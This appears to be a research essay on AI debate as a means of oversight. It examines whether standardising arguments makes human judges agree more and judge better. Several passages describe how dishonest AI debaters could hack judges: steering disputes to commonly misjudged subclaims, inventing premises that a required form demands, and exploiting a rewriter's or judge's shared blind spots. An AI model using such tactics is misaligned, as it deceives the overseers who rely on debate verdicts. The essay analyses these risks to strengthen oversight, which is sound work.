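Researchers can also choose categories to raise the agreement score. According to Visser and colleagues, one study of school pupils' arguments about science projects started with nine of Walton's schemes and replaced them with four general labels. The reported raw agreement was 90% on one text and 84% on another. Visser and colleagues could see no reason for the change except to improve agreement.

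Asking analysts for more detail does not always reduce their agreement. Kawaletz and colleagues' alpha was the same whether or not they counted disagreements about the type of claim (that something was true, was good or should be done). Most of the disagreement was probably about which passages to mark.

Software that learns from human labels does not avoid these problems. Teruel and colleagues trained a classifier on part of their collection, and it never recognised the major claims that the annotators had disputed. Those claims were also rare, so the classifier may have seen too few. A large language model can follow written guidelines without such training, and repeated runs might give very similar labels, but that would show only that the model is consistent with itself, as a single annotator might be. Researchers would need several human annotators to find out whether the model's analysis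 matches what people see in the text. They could replace one of the annotators with the model, as *Debatable Intelligence* did for ratings of speeches.

### Why agreement on structure is not agreement on verdicts

None of these studies asked the annotators which side was right. Two people can both classify "The bridge is unsafe because it is built of batch-7 steel" as an argument from criterion, with the same premise and conclusion, and still disagree about whether the steel is dangerous. Annotators could therefore agree perfectly on structure, with a kappa of 1, and still agree on verdicts no more often than chance. Conversely, the two annotators who gave Clinton's tax argument different labels might both have found it convincing.

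Cabrio and Villata's larger project aims for software that works out which arguments win a debate from a map of attacks and supports. In the usual approach, an argument stands if every argument that attacks it is defeated. Suppose someone objects to the claim about the bridge that a batch-7 bridge in a warm port is safe, and someone else replies that the original bridge meets severe cold. If an annotator marks the reply as an attack on the objection, the objection is defeated and the original claim stands. If another annotator considers the reply unrelated, the objection stands and the claim is defeated.

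A single disputed link can thus reverse the result, and a high agreement score for individual links can hide many differences between whole maps. Cabrio and Villata's maps had an average of nine links for the website debates and 27 for the play. If two annotators had a 95% chance of agreeing on each link, independent of the other links, they would produce identical maps 63% of the time with nine links but only 25% of the time with 27. Many of the differences would not affect who wins, but an average kappa does not show which ones would.

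Even if two analysts drew identical maps, that would settle only what follows from the attacks, not what is true. In *Twelve Angry Men*, one juror relies on an old man's testimony that he heard the boy threaten to kill someone. Another replies that a passing train may have drowned out the words. Every juror could agree that the reply attacks the testimony and still disagree about whether the old man heard the boy.

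## Whether standard procedures make verdicts more consistent

No published experiment appears to have measured how often people agree when they judge the same AI debates with and without standardised arguments. Any evidence that standardisation makes verdicts more consistent therefore has to come from related tasks. The closest is an experiment with argument maps of AI-written reasoning. The rest comes from essay marking, hiring, intelligence analysis and debating, where organisations have long wanted different assessors to reach the same result.

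### What a direct test would need

AISI has called for small-change experiments, which would be similar, but it knows of no earlier work on them. The project *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* is studying how the presentation of arguments influences human judges, and may supply some of the missing data. Existing collections of debates are less helpful. Liu and colleagues point out that these collections rarely record the dialogue, the evidence and the judges' reasons together, which makes it hard to tell whether judges who disagreed had relied on different arguments.

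Carro and colleagues partly standardised their debaters' arguments. They required each debater to keep to one coherent line of reasoning, because two truthful models might otherwise use ambiguous wording to drift towards the same position. But the consultants had to follow the same rule, and no group read arguments written without it, so the experiment can't show whether the rule affected the judges.

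A direct test would give each debate to several judges in its original form and to several others in a standard form. With 100 debates and five judges per form (1,000 verdicts), the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 68% to 77%, if the debates were equally hard. At least two analysts should each put every debate into standard form. If all the judges read the same analyst's version, they might agree more only because that analyst had already chosen an interpretation for them, as in the example of the bridge built of batch-7 steel.

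*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports such results in a useful way. Language-model judges decided the same questions once from a full debate and once from the opening statements alone. The paper counts how many verdicts stayed the same, how many changed from right to wrong and how many changed from wrong to right. Average accuracy would hide some of these changes, because those in opposite directions can cancel out.

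### Argument maps of AI reasoning

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of presenting a language model's reasoning to people. For each of 15 puzzles, the 204 American participants gave an answer, read an explanation that GPT-5.4 had written in support of one answer, and then answered again. Five of the 15 explanations supported a wrong answer.

Some participants saw the explanation as an argument map, with premises and conclusions in boxes and coloured lines for support and objection. The others read it as text with headings and bullet points. Software produced both versions from the same map, so they differed only in presentation. Participants were given either verbal puzzles, such as working out from a timetable of sightings when someone could have gone to the park, or visual puzzles, which involved completing a pattern of shapes.

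| Outcome | Effect of the map on verbal puzzles | Effect of the map on visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong explanation | 14.4 points less often | No significant difference |
| Replaced a wrong explanation's answer with the right one | 12.7 points more often | 23.3 points less often |
| Rejected a correct explanation | No significant difference | 18.6 points more often |
| Followed correct explanations and rejected wrong ones | No significant difference | 16.5 points less often |

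The benefit for verbal puzzles came from the hard ones, where people with a map followed wrong explanations 19.9 points less often and corrected them 18.2 points more often (p = 0.002 for both). Across all verbal puzzles, the p-values were 0.033 and 0.040, which is weak evidence because the researchers tested four related outcomes. Each person also saw only five wrong explanations, and the statistical model allowed for differences between people but not between puzzles, so other wrong explanations might have produced a different result.

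Wang and colleagues think the maps hurt performance on visual puzzles because they turned shapes into abstract statements, which people then had to translate back into shapes and compare with the picture. A list of premises could cause the same problem in a debate about a photograph or a mechanical drawing.

Participants preferred the format that served them worse, so a team that chose a format by asking judges which one they liked would have chosen badly for both types of puzzle. Participants with a map were less satisfied and found the task more demanding on verbal puzzles, where the map served them better, but were more satisfied and more engaged on visual puzzles, where it served them worse.

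The researchers do not report how often participants agreed with one another, and we cannot infer it from the drop in misplaced trust. Suppose a wrong explanation persuades 50% of people as text and 30% as a map. The chance that two people make the same choice about whether to follow it rises from 50% to 58%. If the share persuaded instead drops from 70% to 50%, that chance falls from 58% to 50%. A format can therefore make judges more accurate but less consistent, at least until most of them are right.

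Maps may also affect some judges more than others. A map reduced misplaced trust on verbal puzzles by 19.5 points among people who enjoy effortful thinking, but made no reliable difference among the rest. If both groups had been equally likely to follow a wrong explanation written as text, the map would have made their verdicts differ more. People who enjoy effortful thinking also tended to be more suspicious of correct explanations presented as maps rather than text.

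Earlier cases can influence later ones too. Nearly a quarter of the people who used maps for verbal puzzles linked their confidence in the design to the accuracy of the AI's reasoning. One wrote that after spotting a mistake, "I didn't trust the AI to give me a correct answer". A debate judge who reacted this way might judge the same transcript differently depending on which debates came before it.

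The design of the maps may also make verdicts less consistent. In an earlier round of interviews, ten volunteers tried maps with a full sentence in each box, and some said it was like reading the text again. So Wang and colleagues shortened the boxes to a few words and hid the details until the reader opened the box. This makes a map quicker to scan, but two judges who open different boxes will have read different material.

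Before the experiment, two coders looked for faults in 180 maps and agreed closely (kappa 0.94). Of the 60 maps that defended a wrong answer, 30 drew a false conclusion from valid evidence, 26 contained false or invented evidence and 10 left out an essential constraint. The maps that defended correct answers had almost none of these faults. This gives some support to the idea that a map exposes bad reasoning, but there was no matching test on plain text. GPT-5.4 had also only been asked to justify a wrong answer, whereas debaters trained to win would learn to hide such faults.

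The task resembles static consultancy more than debate. The explanations could include objections, but one model wrote both sides, and nobody had an incentive to find the flaw. Given enough time, people could also solve the puzzles from the information in front of them, whereas debate is meant for questions that judges cannot settle alone.

### Checklists and scoring rubrics

Other fields have mostly standardised the criteria or steps of judgment rather than the material being judged. The table shows what each procedure changes and what it would look like in an AI debate.

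| Procedure | What it standardises | Equivalent for a debate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist or scoring rubric | The criteria | Scoring both debaters on the same listed points |
| Structured job interview | The questions, the criteria and sometimes how scores are combined | Asking both debaters set questions and scoring each reply |
| Mediating assessments protocol | The criteria and the order of the judgments | Deciding each disputed point before choosing an answer |
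| Analysis of competing hypotheses | The layout of the evidence and the steps of the analysis | Marking how well each piece of evidence fits each answer |

Even a detailed checklist leaves a lot of disagreement. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, had three experts evaluate software written by three AI systems. The 55 programming tasks were divided into 365 requirements, such as saving images at a certain resolution in a certain folder. The experts discussed basic standards beforehand but received few instructions, then independently decided whether each program met each requirement.

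Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of these decisions. After discussion, the group judged that the systems had met about 37% of the requirements on average. If each expert had initially marked the same share as met, the disagreement rates would correspond to kappas from about 0.78 down to 0.35. This is a wide range for such concrete questions, and most points in an AI debate would be harder to check.

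Zhuge and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to experts missing information, such as an error message that revealed a small but serious bug. They also report that the experts interpreted ambiguous requirements differently, in which case neither expert was necessarily wrong. A list of requirements shows people where to look, but it can't ensure that they notice the same things or interpret each requirement the same way. The study had no comparison group without the list, so the list may still have improved agreement.

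The first round took an estimated 58 hours of work, or about seven minutes per program for each expert. Reaching a consensus took another 28.5 hours. The procedure produced the final agreement, so that agreement doesn't show whether a second group of experts would have reached the same decisions. Carro and colleagues tested the effect of requiring agreement by having three copies of a language model discuss a debate. Models in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time when the group could remain divided and 53.8% when it had to agree. In panels where most members started with a true general belief, the requirement to agree lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9%.

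Essay marking offers a broader comparison, because schools and universities use scoring rubrics, which list the qualities to assess and describe each level of performance. In 2007, Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they score each quality separately, are written for the specific topic, and come with examples or training for assessors. Most of the exact agreement rates they collected were still between 55% and 75%. They also concluded that a rubric alone does not make scores valid, meaning that assessors can apply it consistently and still measure the wrong thing.

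Debate researchers could easily provide training and sample debates, but topic-specific rubrics would be harder to write. Each new question would need its own rubric, written by someone who knows which considerations matter. For the questions where people most need help, that person might need to know the answer already.

In a 2021 experiment by Jönsson, Balan and Hartell, teachers graded students' work in English or mathematics. Some graded each assignment and then used those grades to choose a final one, while others gave a single grade for all the work together. The teachers who graded each assignment agreed more about the final grade. The effect was statistically significant in English but weaker in mathematics. However, the teachers who gave only an overall grade referred to the criteria more often when explaining their decisions. A debate judge who scored every round might therefore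 reach more consistent verdicts without explaining them any better. The students' work had no correct grade, so the experiment could not test accuracy.

Experience and written criteria are not enough on their own to make judgments consistent. In 2016, Bloxham and colleagues studied 24 experienced university assessors in four subjects and found that they noticed different qualities in students' work. Even assessors who used the same criterion could rank or score the work differently. The researchers doubted that universities could eliminate this variation, because so much of the judgment is tacit.

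### Ratings of intelligence reports

Intelligence reports are closer to AI debates than most student essays are, because the assessor has to judge whether someone else's evidence supports a conclusion. American intelligence agencies have had common standards for these reports since 2007, including standards for the quality of sources, the expression of uncertainty and the treatment of alternative explanations. In 2019, Marcoci and colleagues tested whether people could apply these standards reliably. Fifteen raters used a rubric based on them to score 64 reports on hypothetical problems.

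Although the raters shared a rubric and had training and practice in using the scale, their individual ratings had poor reliability, so one rater's score could not substitute for another's. The averages of several raters had good to excellent reliability, and the researchers recommended at least three raters per report. Because all the raters used the rubric, the study can't show whether it improved on rating by overall impression.

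The improvement from averaging follows from a general formula. If the scores of any two raters have a correlation of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The formula gives the expected correlation between one group's average rating and that of another group of the same size. When r is 0.4, the result is 0.67 for three raters and 0.91 for fifteen. Adding raters raises this figure without making individual raters agree more, and the formula doesn't measure whether their ratings are correct. Voudouris makes the same distinction in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* about juries for AI debates, which help only when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated.

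Marcoci and colleagues also measured the quality of reasoning, not whether the conclusions were right. A well-reasoned report can have a false conclusion if its evidence is misleading. A debate judge using a similar rubric could consistently favour the debater who reasons better and still choose the wrong answer.

### Structured interviews and mediating assessments

The strongest evidence that structure makes people agree more comes from hiring. In an unstructured job interview, each interviewer asks whatever seems interesting and forms an impression. In a structured one, every candidate gets the same questions, and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. In 1995, Conway, Jako and Goodman combined 111 estimates of agreement between interviewers and found that standardising the questions, the way answers were evaluated, and the way several ratings were combined all affected reliability.

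They also estimated that, because unreliable scores predict poorly, the correlation between interview scores and job performance could be at most 0.67 for highly structured interviews and 0.34 for unstructured ones. A 2022 review by Sackett and colleagues found a similar gap in actual predictions, with average correlations of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Structure therefore seems to improve both agreement and accuracy in hiring, though these reviews compare different studies, and employers who use structured interviews may also differ in other ways.

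Standard questions helped more when interviewers met the candidate separately than when they sat on the same panel, probably because separate interviewers who ask different questions receive different evidence. Judges who read the same static transcript are like the panel, so they have less to gain from standard questions. Judges in interactive debates are more like the separate interviewers because they ask their own questions.

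Conway and colleagues' results on combining ratings are more directly relevant. They found that making several ratings helped when a formula combined them, but found no evidence that it helped when interviewers combined them by intuition. For a debate, the formula would have to fit the argument. Suppose the case for an answer rests on five points, and two judges each have an independent 90% chance of accepting each point. They agree on any one point 82% of the time. They agree on the verdict 98% of the time if the answer wins when a judge accepts a majority of the points, but only 52% of the time if a judge must accept all five. The majority rule produces more agreement, but it is the wrong rule for an argument that fails when any one of its points is false.

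In 2019, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, adapted structured interviewing to business decisions. In their mediating assessments protocol, decision-makers list the key assessments in advance, make each one independently based on the facts, and form an overall judgment only after completing them all. For an acquisition, the assessments might include the target company's finances and the strength of its management. The protocol is meant to stop an early impression from influencing the rest of the evaluation.

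Unlike the formula in the interview research, the protocol leaves the final decision to intuition. Kahneman based this partly on his work for the Israeli army in the 1950s, when he had interviewers rate recruits on six traits and then give an overall intuitive rating. The average of the six ratings predicted soldiers' later performance better than the army's earlier interviews had, and the intuitive rating did about as well as that average. These results are about accuracy, not whether two interviewers would have rated a recruit alike.

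The protocol would suit a debate judge fairly well, since the judge could decide whether each quoted source was reliable and whether each key premise was true before choosing between the answers. But a debate judge may not know which points matter until the debaters have argued, while companies can list most of their assessments before they see a proposal. If each judge then wrote a separate list, they would all assess their points before choosing an answer, but they might assess different points.

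### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The analysis of competing hypotheses, the procedure that most resembles judging a debate, has done worst in tests. Richards Heuer of the CIA developed it. An analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence in a grid, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is supposed to prevent confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for an explanation one already prefers.

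Dhami, Belton and Mandel tested the method in 2019 with 50 intelligence analysts, randomly assigning them to use it or not. The analysts had to judge which of several hypotheses was right, and the researchers knew the correct probabilities. Those trained in the method did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and the researchers saw signs that it might make judgments less consistent and less accurate.

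In a 2018 study, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts who used the method were better at assessing which information was useful, but slightly less accurate in their final probabilities than colleagues who used no particular method. A standard procedure might likewise make debate judges better at spotting relevant premises while their verdicts stayed the same or got worse.

Mandel and colleagues had much more success when they standardised how they processed the analysts' finished estimates. They first adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that those for competing explanations added up to 100%, and then averaged them across analysts. Together, these steps reduced the average error by 61%. Debate judges might gain less, because those who divide 100% between two answers already give probabilities that add up correctly and would benefit only from the averaging.

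These experiments are small, and analysts with more practice might use the grid better. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a procedure works because its steps are sensible. A judge filling in a grid can make a mistake in any cell, and the method's count of evidence for and against may not reflect how strong each piece is.

### Training people to map arguments

Making argument maps may teach skills that reading them does not. Cullen and colleagues (2018) studied a 12-week university seminar in which students used software to map arguments from philosophy papers and received weekly feedback. Their scores on the logical reasoning section of the American law school admission test improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than those of other students. Assessors who did not know which students had taken the seminar also marked its students' essays 0.87 standard deviations higher.

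The seminar standardised a way of analysing arguments, and it improved students' accuracy on questions with known answers. The study did not measure whether students who took it agreed more often when they judged the same argument. Better reasoning would tend to increase agreement on questions with clear answers, but not necessarily on questions that depend on an uncertain fact. Students chose their courses, so those in the seminar may have been more motivated than the comparison group, and they received regular feedback as well as practice with maps.

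Twelve weeks of teaching would be expensive for a large pool of judges but practical for a small expert panel. The trained judges could work from ordinary transcripts, so no one else would have to rewrite the arguments for them.

### Scoring in debating competitions

Competitive debating already uses common instructions and score sheets. Liu and colleagues note that competition judges are told to decide on the evidence presented rather than their own knowledge of the topic. This rule could reduce disagreement caused by differences in expertise, but it would be risky in a debate about facts, because a judge who knew of something both debaters had overlooked would have to ignore it. Liu and colleagues also recommend recording judges' expertise and asking judges for reasons that ideally refer to a rubric.

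The available experiments with scoring sheets do not show whether the sheets make judges more consistent. In the experiment by Belluzzo and colleagues, every rater both scored the debaters and chose a winner, so there was no comparison group that chose a winner without scoring.

In *InspireDebate* (2025), people scored debates on 100 topics for qualities such as clarity, relevance, arrangement and emotional appeal. If two people's scores for the same quality differed by two points or more, the debate had to be scored again. The final scores were therefore bound to be close, however much the first ones had differed. Two people choosing whole numbers from one to five at random would pass this check 52% of the time, or 89% of the time if they had up to three tries.

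A rule like this can catch slips of attention, but only the first round of scores shows how consistent the judges were. Which qualities judges should score also depends on the aim. Emotional appeal is reasonable to score when the aim is to find the more persuasive speaker, but a judge looking for the true answer would do better to disregard it.

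## Building standardised arguments into a debate, and how that can fail

A team that wants to standardise arguments, despite the thin evidence for doing so, must choose who will standardise them. The debaters can write in a fixed form, a third AI system can rewrite their text, or the judge can fill in a structured form before deciding. The choice affects how much the procedure costs, who can catch a distorted argument and what a dishonest debater can exploit.

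### Three places for the procedure

| | Debaters write in the form | A third system rewrites | The judge fills in a form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The question and the opponent's last turn | The debaters' finished text | The transcript |
| Output | Numbered premises and a conclusion | The same, beside the original or in its place | An answer on each listed point, then a verdict |
| Main cost | Space in each turn | Someone's time to check the result, once per debate | Extra time for every judge |
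| Who can check faithfulness | Nobody needs to, since the words are the debater's own | The debaters or an independent reader | Researchers, by comparing forms with the transcript |
| Typical failure | A valid argument with a false premise | A lost qualification | No place for a detail that matters |

When debaters write their arguments in the standard form themselves, nobody else has to interpret them. A debater who writes "Every bridge built of batch-7 steel is unsafe" has committed to that claim, and the opponent can attack it by line number. A fixed form may also make manipulation harder. Kenton and colleagues, who trained debaters on mathematics problems in 2026, think debaters will learn to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

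However, the restriction can favour the dishonest debater. For example, if the honest debater knows only that several batch-7 bridges have failed, she cannot validly conclude that "this bridge is unsafe" and has to weaken her conclusion. A dishonest debater can invent whatever premise the form requires. Software will confirm that his argument is valid, and a judge may take this as a sign that it is sound. The display should therefore state only that the conclusion follows if the premises are true, and mark the premises that the opponent disputes.

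A third system lets debaters write freely and then standardises their arguments, but someone has to check that the standardised versions are accurate. If a person spends five minutes checking each of six turns, that takes half an hour per debate, three times as long as the OpenAI team allowed its judges. The debaters know what they meant, but they have reasons to misreport it. A debater might approve a version that improves her argument and reject an accurate one that exposes a gap. Her opponent could object to flattering versions, but then someone has to settle a second dispute about what she meant.

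Suppose a debater writes, "The bridge is unsafe in severe cold unless the city heats the deck," and the rewriter drops the condition about heating. Her opponent replies that the city does heat the deck, and she appears to have lost a point she had already conceded. A rewriter that drops a qualification from one sentence in 50 will damage about a third of 20-sentence debates. Judges who see only the rewritten text can't notice the omission.

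Having another AI system check the rewriter may not help much. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on using AI for safety research, warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI systems' outputs more alike than people's. A checker built on the same model as the rewriter could overlook the same qualification. The paper also argues that training pushes an AI system's mistakes toward those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Debaters rewarded on the rewritten text could similarly learn which phrases the rewriter tends to strengthen.

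If the judge fills in a form, the transcript stays intact, but every verdict takes longer. A form that takes ten minutes adds 50 minutes of judging time to a debate with five judges. Also, nobody normally checks whether a judge has summarised an argument correctly before deciding on it.

The form can also direct attention away from what matters. Suppose its only questions are whether each side cited a source and whether that source is reliable. If one debater cites a genuine inspection report from before a flood damaged the bridge, the judge can tick both boxes without considering the date. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists satisficing (ending a search at the first good-enough answer) among the distortions in human feedback, and a completed form could encourage it. An open question at the end, such as "What else affected your decision?",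 would give the judge a place to mention the flood, but judges would answer it differently, and the form was supposed to reduce such differences.

### Which wrong verdicts a form could prevent

Judges' past mistakes suggest what standardisation could fix. Khan and colleagues looked for the cause of each of the 161 wrong verdicts among their human judges' 953. In debates, most wrong verdicts were due to the debater with the right answer, who had usually chosen poor quotes. A rewriter can't add a better quote. A form that required a quote for every premise might make the gap obvious, but the debater would still have to find one.

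Standardisation is more likely to help when judges are inattentive or debates are confusing. Khan and colleagues recorded inattention in debates almost three times as often as confusion (25 to 9). A short list of premises could help with both if it includes the key evidence.

In their 2024 experiments with language-model judges, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had decided wrongly. Twelve came from a logic task, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge had not used the objection. Software that tests validity would probably have caught many of these errors.

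The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater read it in a way that supported its answer. Both readings could lead to a valid list of premises, so standardising the arguments would not have settled which reading was right. Someone would have had to clarify the question before the debate began.

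### How a shared procedure can make errors alike

A procedure that makes judges more consistent can make a panel of them less accurate. After reading a debate, single judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues were right 57.6% of the time. If three such judges decide independently, the probability that a majority is right is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.191 + 0.422 = 0.613.

The panel gains almost four points because two judges often outvote a third who is mistaken. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the gain disappears and the panel is right 57.6% of the time. The table also shows an intermediate case, where all the judges share a single verdict in half of the debates and decide independently in the rest.

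| Judges | Independent errors | Common verdict in half of the debates | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.3% | 59.5% | 57.6% |
| 9 | 68.1% | 62.9% | 57.6% |
| 101 | about 94% | about 76% | 57.6% |

The column for independent errors illustrates the Condorcet jury theorem. According to *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2022), the theorem holds that adding independent reviewers raises accuracy when each is right at least half the time.

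Now suppose a standard form raises each judge's accuracy from 57.6% to 60% but makes all the judges err on the same debates. Agreement between two judges rises from 51% to 100%, but the accuracy of a three-judge panel falls from 61.3% to 60%, and that of a nine-judge panel falls from 68.1% to 60%. The form would look like a success in a study that reported only agreement and individual accuracy.

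This could easily happen with the bridge. Some judges who read the original text would notice that the debater had allowed for a heated deck, and they might outvote the others. If the rewriter has deleted those words, no judge will see them. The blog post *Violations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* describes a similar trade-off in organisations, where voters who have adopted a shared framework are easier to manage, but the organisation loses much of the benefit of pooling their votes.

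Unanimity also becomes weaker evidence. *When consensus acquits* traces the rule that a court should convict when enough jurors vote for conviction to Condorcet. If nine independent judges with 57.6% accuracy all choose A, and A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are about 16 to 1 (0.576/0.424 to the ninth power). If a shared procedure makes the judges always agree, nine votes are no stronger evidence than one, and the odds are about 1.4 to 1, so a team that treats unanimous verdicts as safe would be badly overconfident.

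Panels of language models already have this problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each item. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent votes. A common formula for the effective number of votes is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. It gives two votes for nine judges when r is about 0.44. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the effective number of votes above about 2.3.

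Weighting the judges differently doesn't restore the lost independence. Abramowitz and colleagues note that an optimal weighting exists when reviewers are independent and their accuracies are known. The standard weight is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is a judge's accuracy, so one judge who is 80% accurate outweighs four who are each 57.6% accurate. AISI asks whether giving less weight to poorly calibrated judges would improve training. That might help, but if all the judges read the same distorted argument, no weighting can recover what the rewriter left out.

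A team that uses one judge per debate faces the same risk during training. A debater meets thousands of judges one at a time, and if they all use a procedure with the same blind spot, the debater can learn to exploit it.

### Judge hacking and the case for diverse juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata develop this concern for recursive debate in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). Carro and colleagues summarise the paper as arguing that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. A dishonest debater could steer the dispute towards a subclaim that most people misjudge, and similar judges would all make the same mistake.

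Average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider worst-case robustness crucial, meaning that the jury must correctly judge every claim a dishonest debater could reach.

For example, suppose a debater can steer the dispute to any of 100 final questions, and each judge has a fixed 2% of such questions that they always answer wrongly. A single judge has an 87% chance of getting at least one of the 100 wrong, so the debater can usually win. Three judges who get the same questions wrong are no better. If their errors are independent, the chance that a majority is wrong on at least one question falls to 11%. With 1,000 questions to choose from, that chance rises to 69%, but a jury of seven such judges reduces it to 0.5%.

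AISI's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats the same problem mathematically. It assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim, may overrule the human answer on up to that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold if a fraction ε of the answers were wrong.

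The guarantee depends on which set of questions is used to define ε, the fraction that people judge wrongly. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters bring them almost entirely questions from that 1%. A standard form could make this worse if it rewrites ordinary claims as sentences unlike those people are used to judging. Researchers could check for these problems by collecting the final questions that trained debaters produce. A commenter objects that nobody can measure ε when the right answers are unknown. The reply is that larger teams with more expertise and time can often find better answers, which gives a partial check.

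Diverse juries are another way to address the problem, because they make it less likely that every juror gets the same question wrong. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that researchers have barely examined the cognitive and social properties of the human judgments used in training, so nobody knows how much jurors' blind spots differ. People from different professions might still share most of them. Carro and colleagues' tests with language models hint that diversity can help. In discussions among seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one, but in mixed panels they gave up a wrong answer more often.

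Jurors could also read different versions of the debate, with some reading the original transcript, some a list of premises, and some a list written by a different system. A qualification missing from one list would then mislead only the jurors who read that list. Jurors would probably agree less than if they all read the same list, but their disagreement would be useful because it would show that the verdict depended on the rewriting.

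Supporters of standardisation can reply that explicit premises are easier to challenge. An error that all the judges share is most dangerous when nobody mentions it. If "the city does not heat the deck" appears as premise 3, the opponent can deny it and point to the city's records, and all the judges can correct their mistake at once. This reply applies to a debate, which has a second debater to challenge premises, but not to a jury reading a single report.

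This is a good reason to make debaters state their premises, but a weaker reason to give judges nothing else to read, because an opponent can only challenge a premise that is on the list. The opponent also has to persuade the judge, and in the logic debates that Kenton and colleagues examined, the losing side had often found the flaw. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* accordingly treats good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

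### A test of free and standardised debates

The test outlined earlier, in which separate groups of judges read free and standardised versions of the same debates, could show which effect is larger. Researchers should include both debates that the honest side originally won and debates that it lost, since standardising the arguments could help judges with one kind and hurt them with the other. Some of the honest side's losses will have been bad luck, and new judges would do better on those in any format. Researchers should therefore compare the two new groups with each other, not with the original judges.

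With 100 debates and five judges per form, as suggested earlier, 100 judges could each read ten debates. Assigning judges to a form at random would make the groups comparable. Each judge would reread two of their debates some weeks later, with names and surface details changed, which gives 100 repeated pairs per form. If judges repeat their own verdict about 80% of the time, the margin of error is roughly eight points, so only a large change in self-consistency would be detectable.

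A third group should read a version that someone has shortened and tidied without putting it in a standard form. If this group improves as much as the standardised group, the benefit comes from shorter text.

Liu and colleagues at Brown University propose recording three linked kinds of data: the ordered dialogue with each speaker's role, each piece of evidence with its source and excerpt, and the verdict with the judge's reasons. They recommend giving AI debaters a fixed set of evidence, so that the result does not depend on what each debater happens to find online. They also match possible biases to the records that could reveal them. For instance, anchoring might show up as an effect of speaking position, and the halo effect (letting one good impression colour everything else) as an effect of who the speaker or cited author is.

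Judges' stated reasons would show whether those who agreed had relied on the same premise. They could also expose a bad rewrite, such as when a judge rejects an argument because of a claim its debater never made. Judges do not always know what influenced them, as Dhami's study of magistrates suggests, so their reasons need to be checked against what changes their verdicts.

*Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* describes a suitable check, moving the same advantage from one side of a debate to the other to see whether the winner changes. Here, some judges could see the honest side as numbered premises and the dishonest side as free text, while other judges see the reverse. If the side with numbered premises tends to win whichever answer it defends, judges are rewarding the format.

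Verdicts alone would not show whether judges had become better at telling true claims from false ones or had only adopted the same level of strictness. *Can We Trust the Judge?* proposes having judges rate each subclaim and applying signal detection theory, which separates the two. Its measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of true subclaims the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false ones the judge accepts. The function z converts each rate into a point on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A judge who can't tell true from false has a d′ of 0. If there are equal numbers of true and false subclaims and the judge doesn't favour either answer, a judge with a d′ of 1 is right about 69% of the time, and one with a d′ of 2 about 84%. The essay gives 75% for a d′ of 1, which is close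 to the figure for picking the true claim from a pair.

Suppose one judge accepts 80% of true subclaims and 30% of false ones, and another accepts 60% and 13%. Both have a d′ of about 1.4, so they are about equally good at telling true subclaims from false ones, but they will often disagree because the second is much stricter. A standard form that made them similarly strict would raise agreement without changing d′.

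The essay also proposes using a statistic called meta-d′ to measure whether judges are more confident when they are right. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1 when a judge's confidence reflects all the information they used to tell true subclaims from false ones. Both statistics need many subclaims per judge. A judge who accepts all ten true subclaims in a debate has an infinite d′ unless the researchers apply a correction. Subclaims from one debate also depend on each other. And a judge can assess nine out of ten correctly but get the one that decides the verdict wrong.

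The essay proposes adding an AI system that warns judges about subclaims likely to exploit their biases, or hides those subclaims. It acknowledges that whether such a system could recognise manipulation in ordinary argument is an open question. The system would also be another procedure that all judges share, so a false alarm about a true subclaim could mislead the whole jury.

The main results should include agreement between judges, corrected for chance, and each judge's agreement with their own earlier verdicts. They should also include accuracy for both single judges and panels, because a shared procedure can raise one while lowering the other. The number of debates that all five judges get wrong is particularly informative. Five independent judges with 57.6% accuracy would all be wrong in only 1.4 debates out of 100. Real debates differ in difficulty, so the count will be higher even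 with free text, but a further rise in the standardised group would be a clear warning that the shared procedure is leading judges to the same mistakes.

Researchers can measure calibration by comparing judges' stated probabilities with how often they are right, or by using a logarithmic score like the one in Michael and colleagues' experiment. When they measure time, they should include rewriting and checking as well as judging. If the standard form doubles the total time, a fair comparison would use twice as many judges for the free text.

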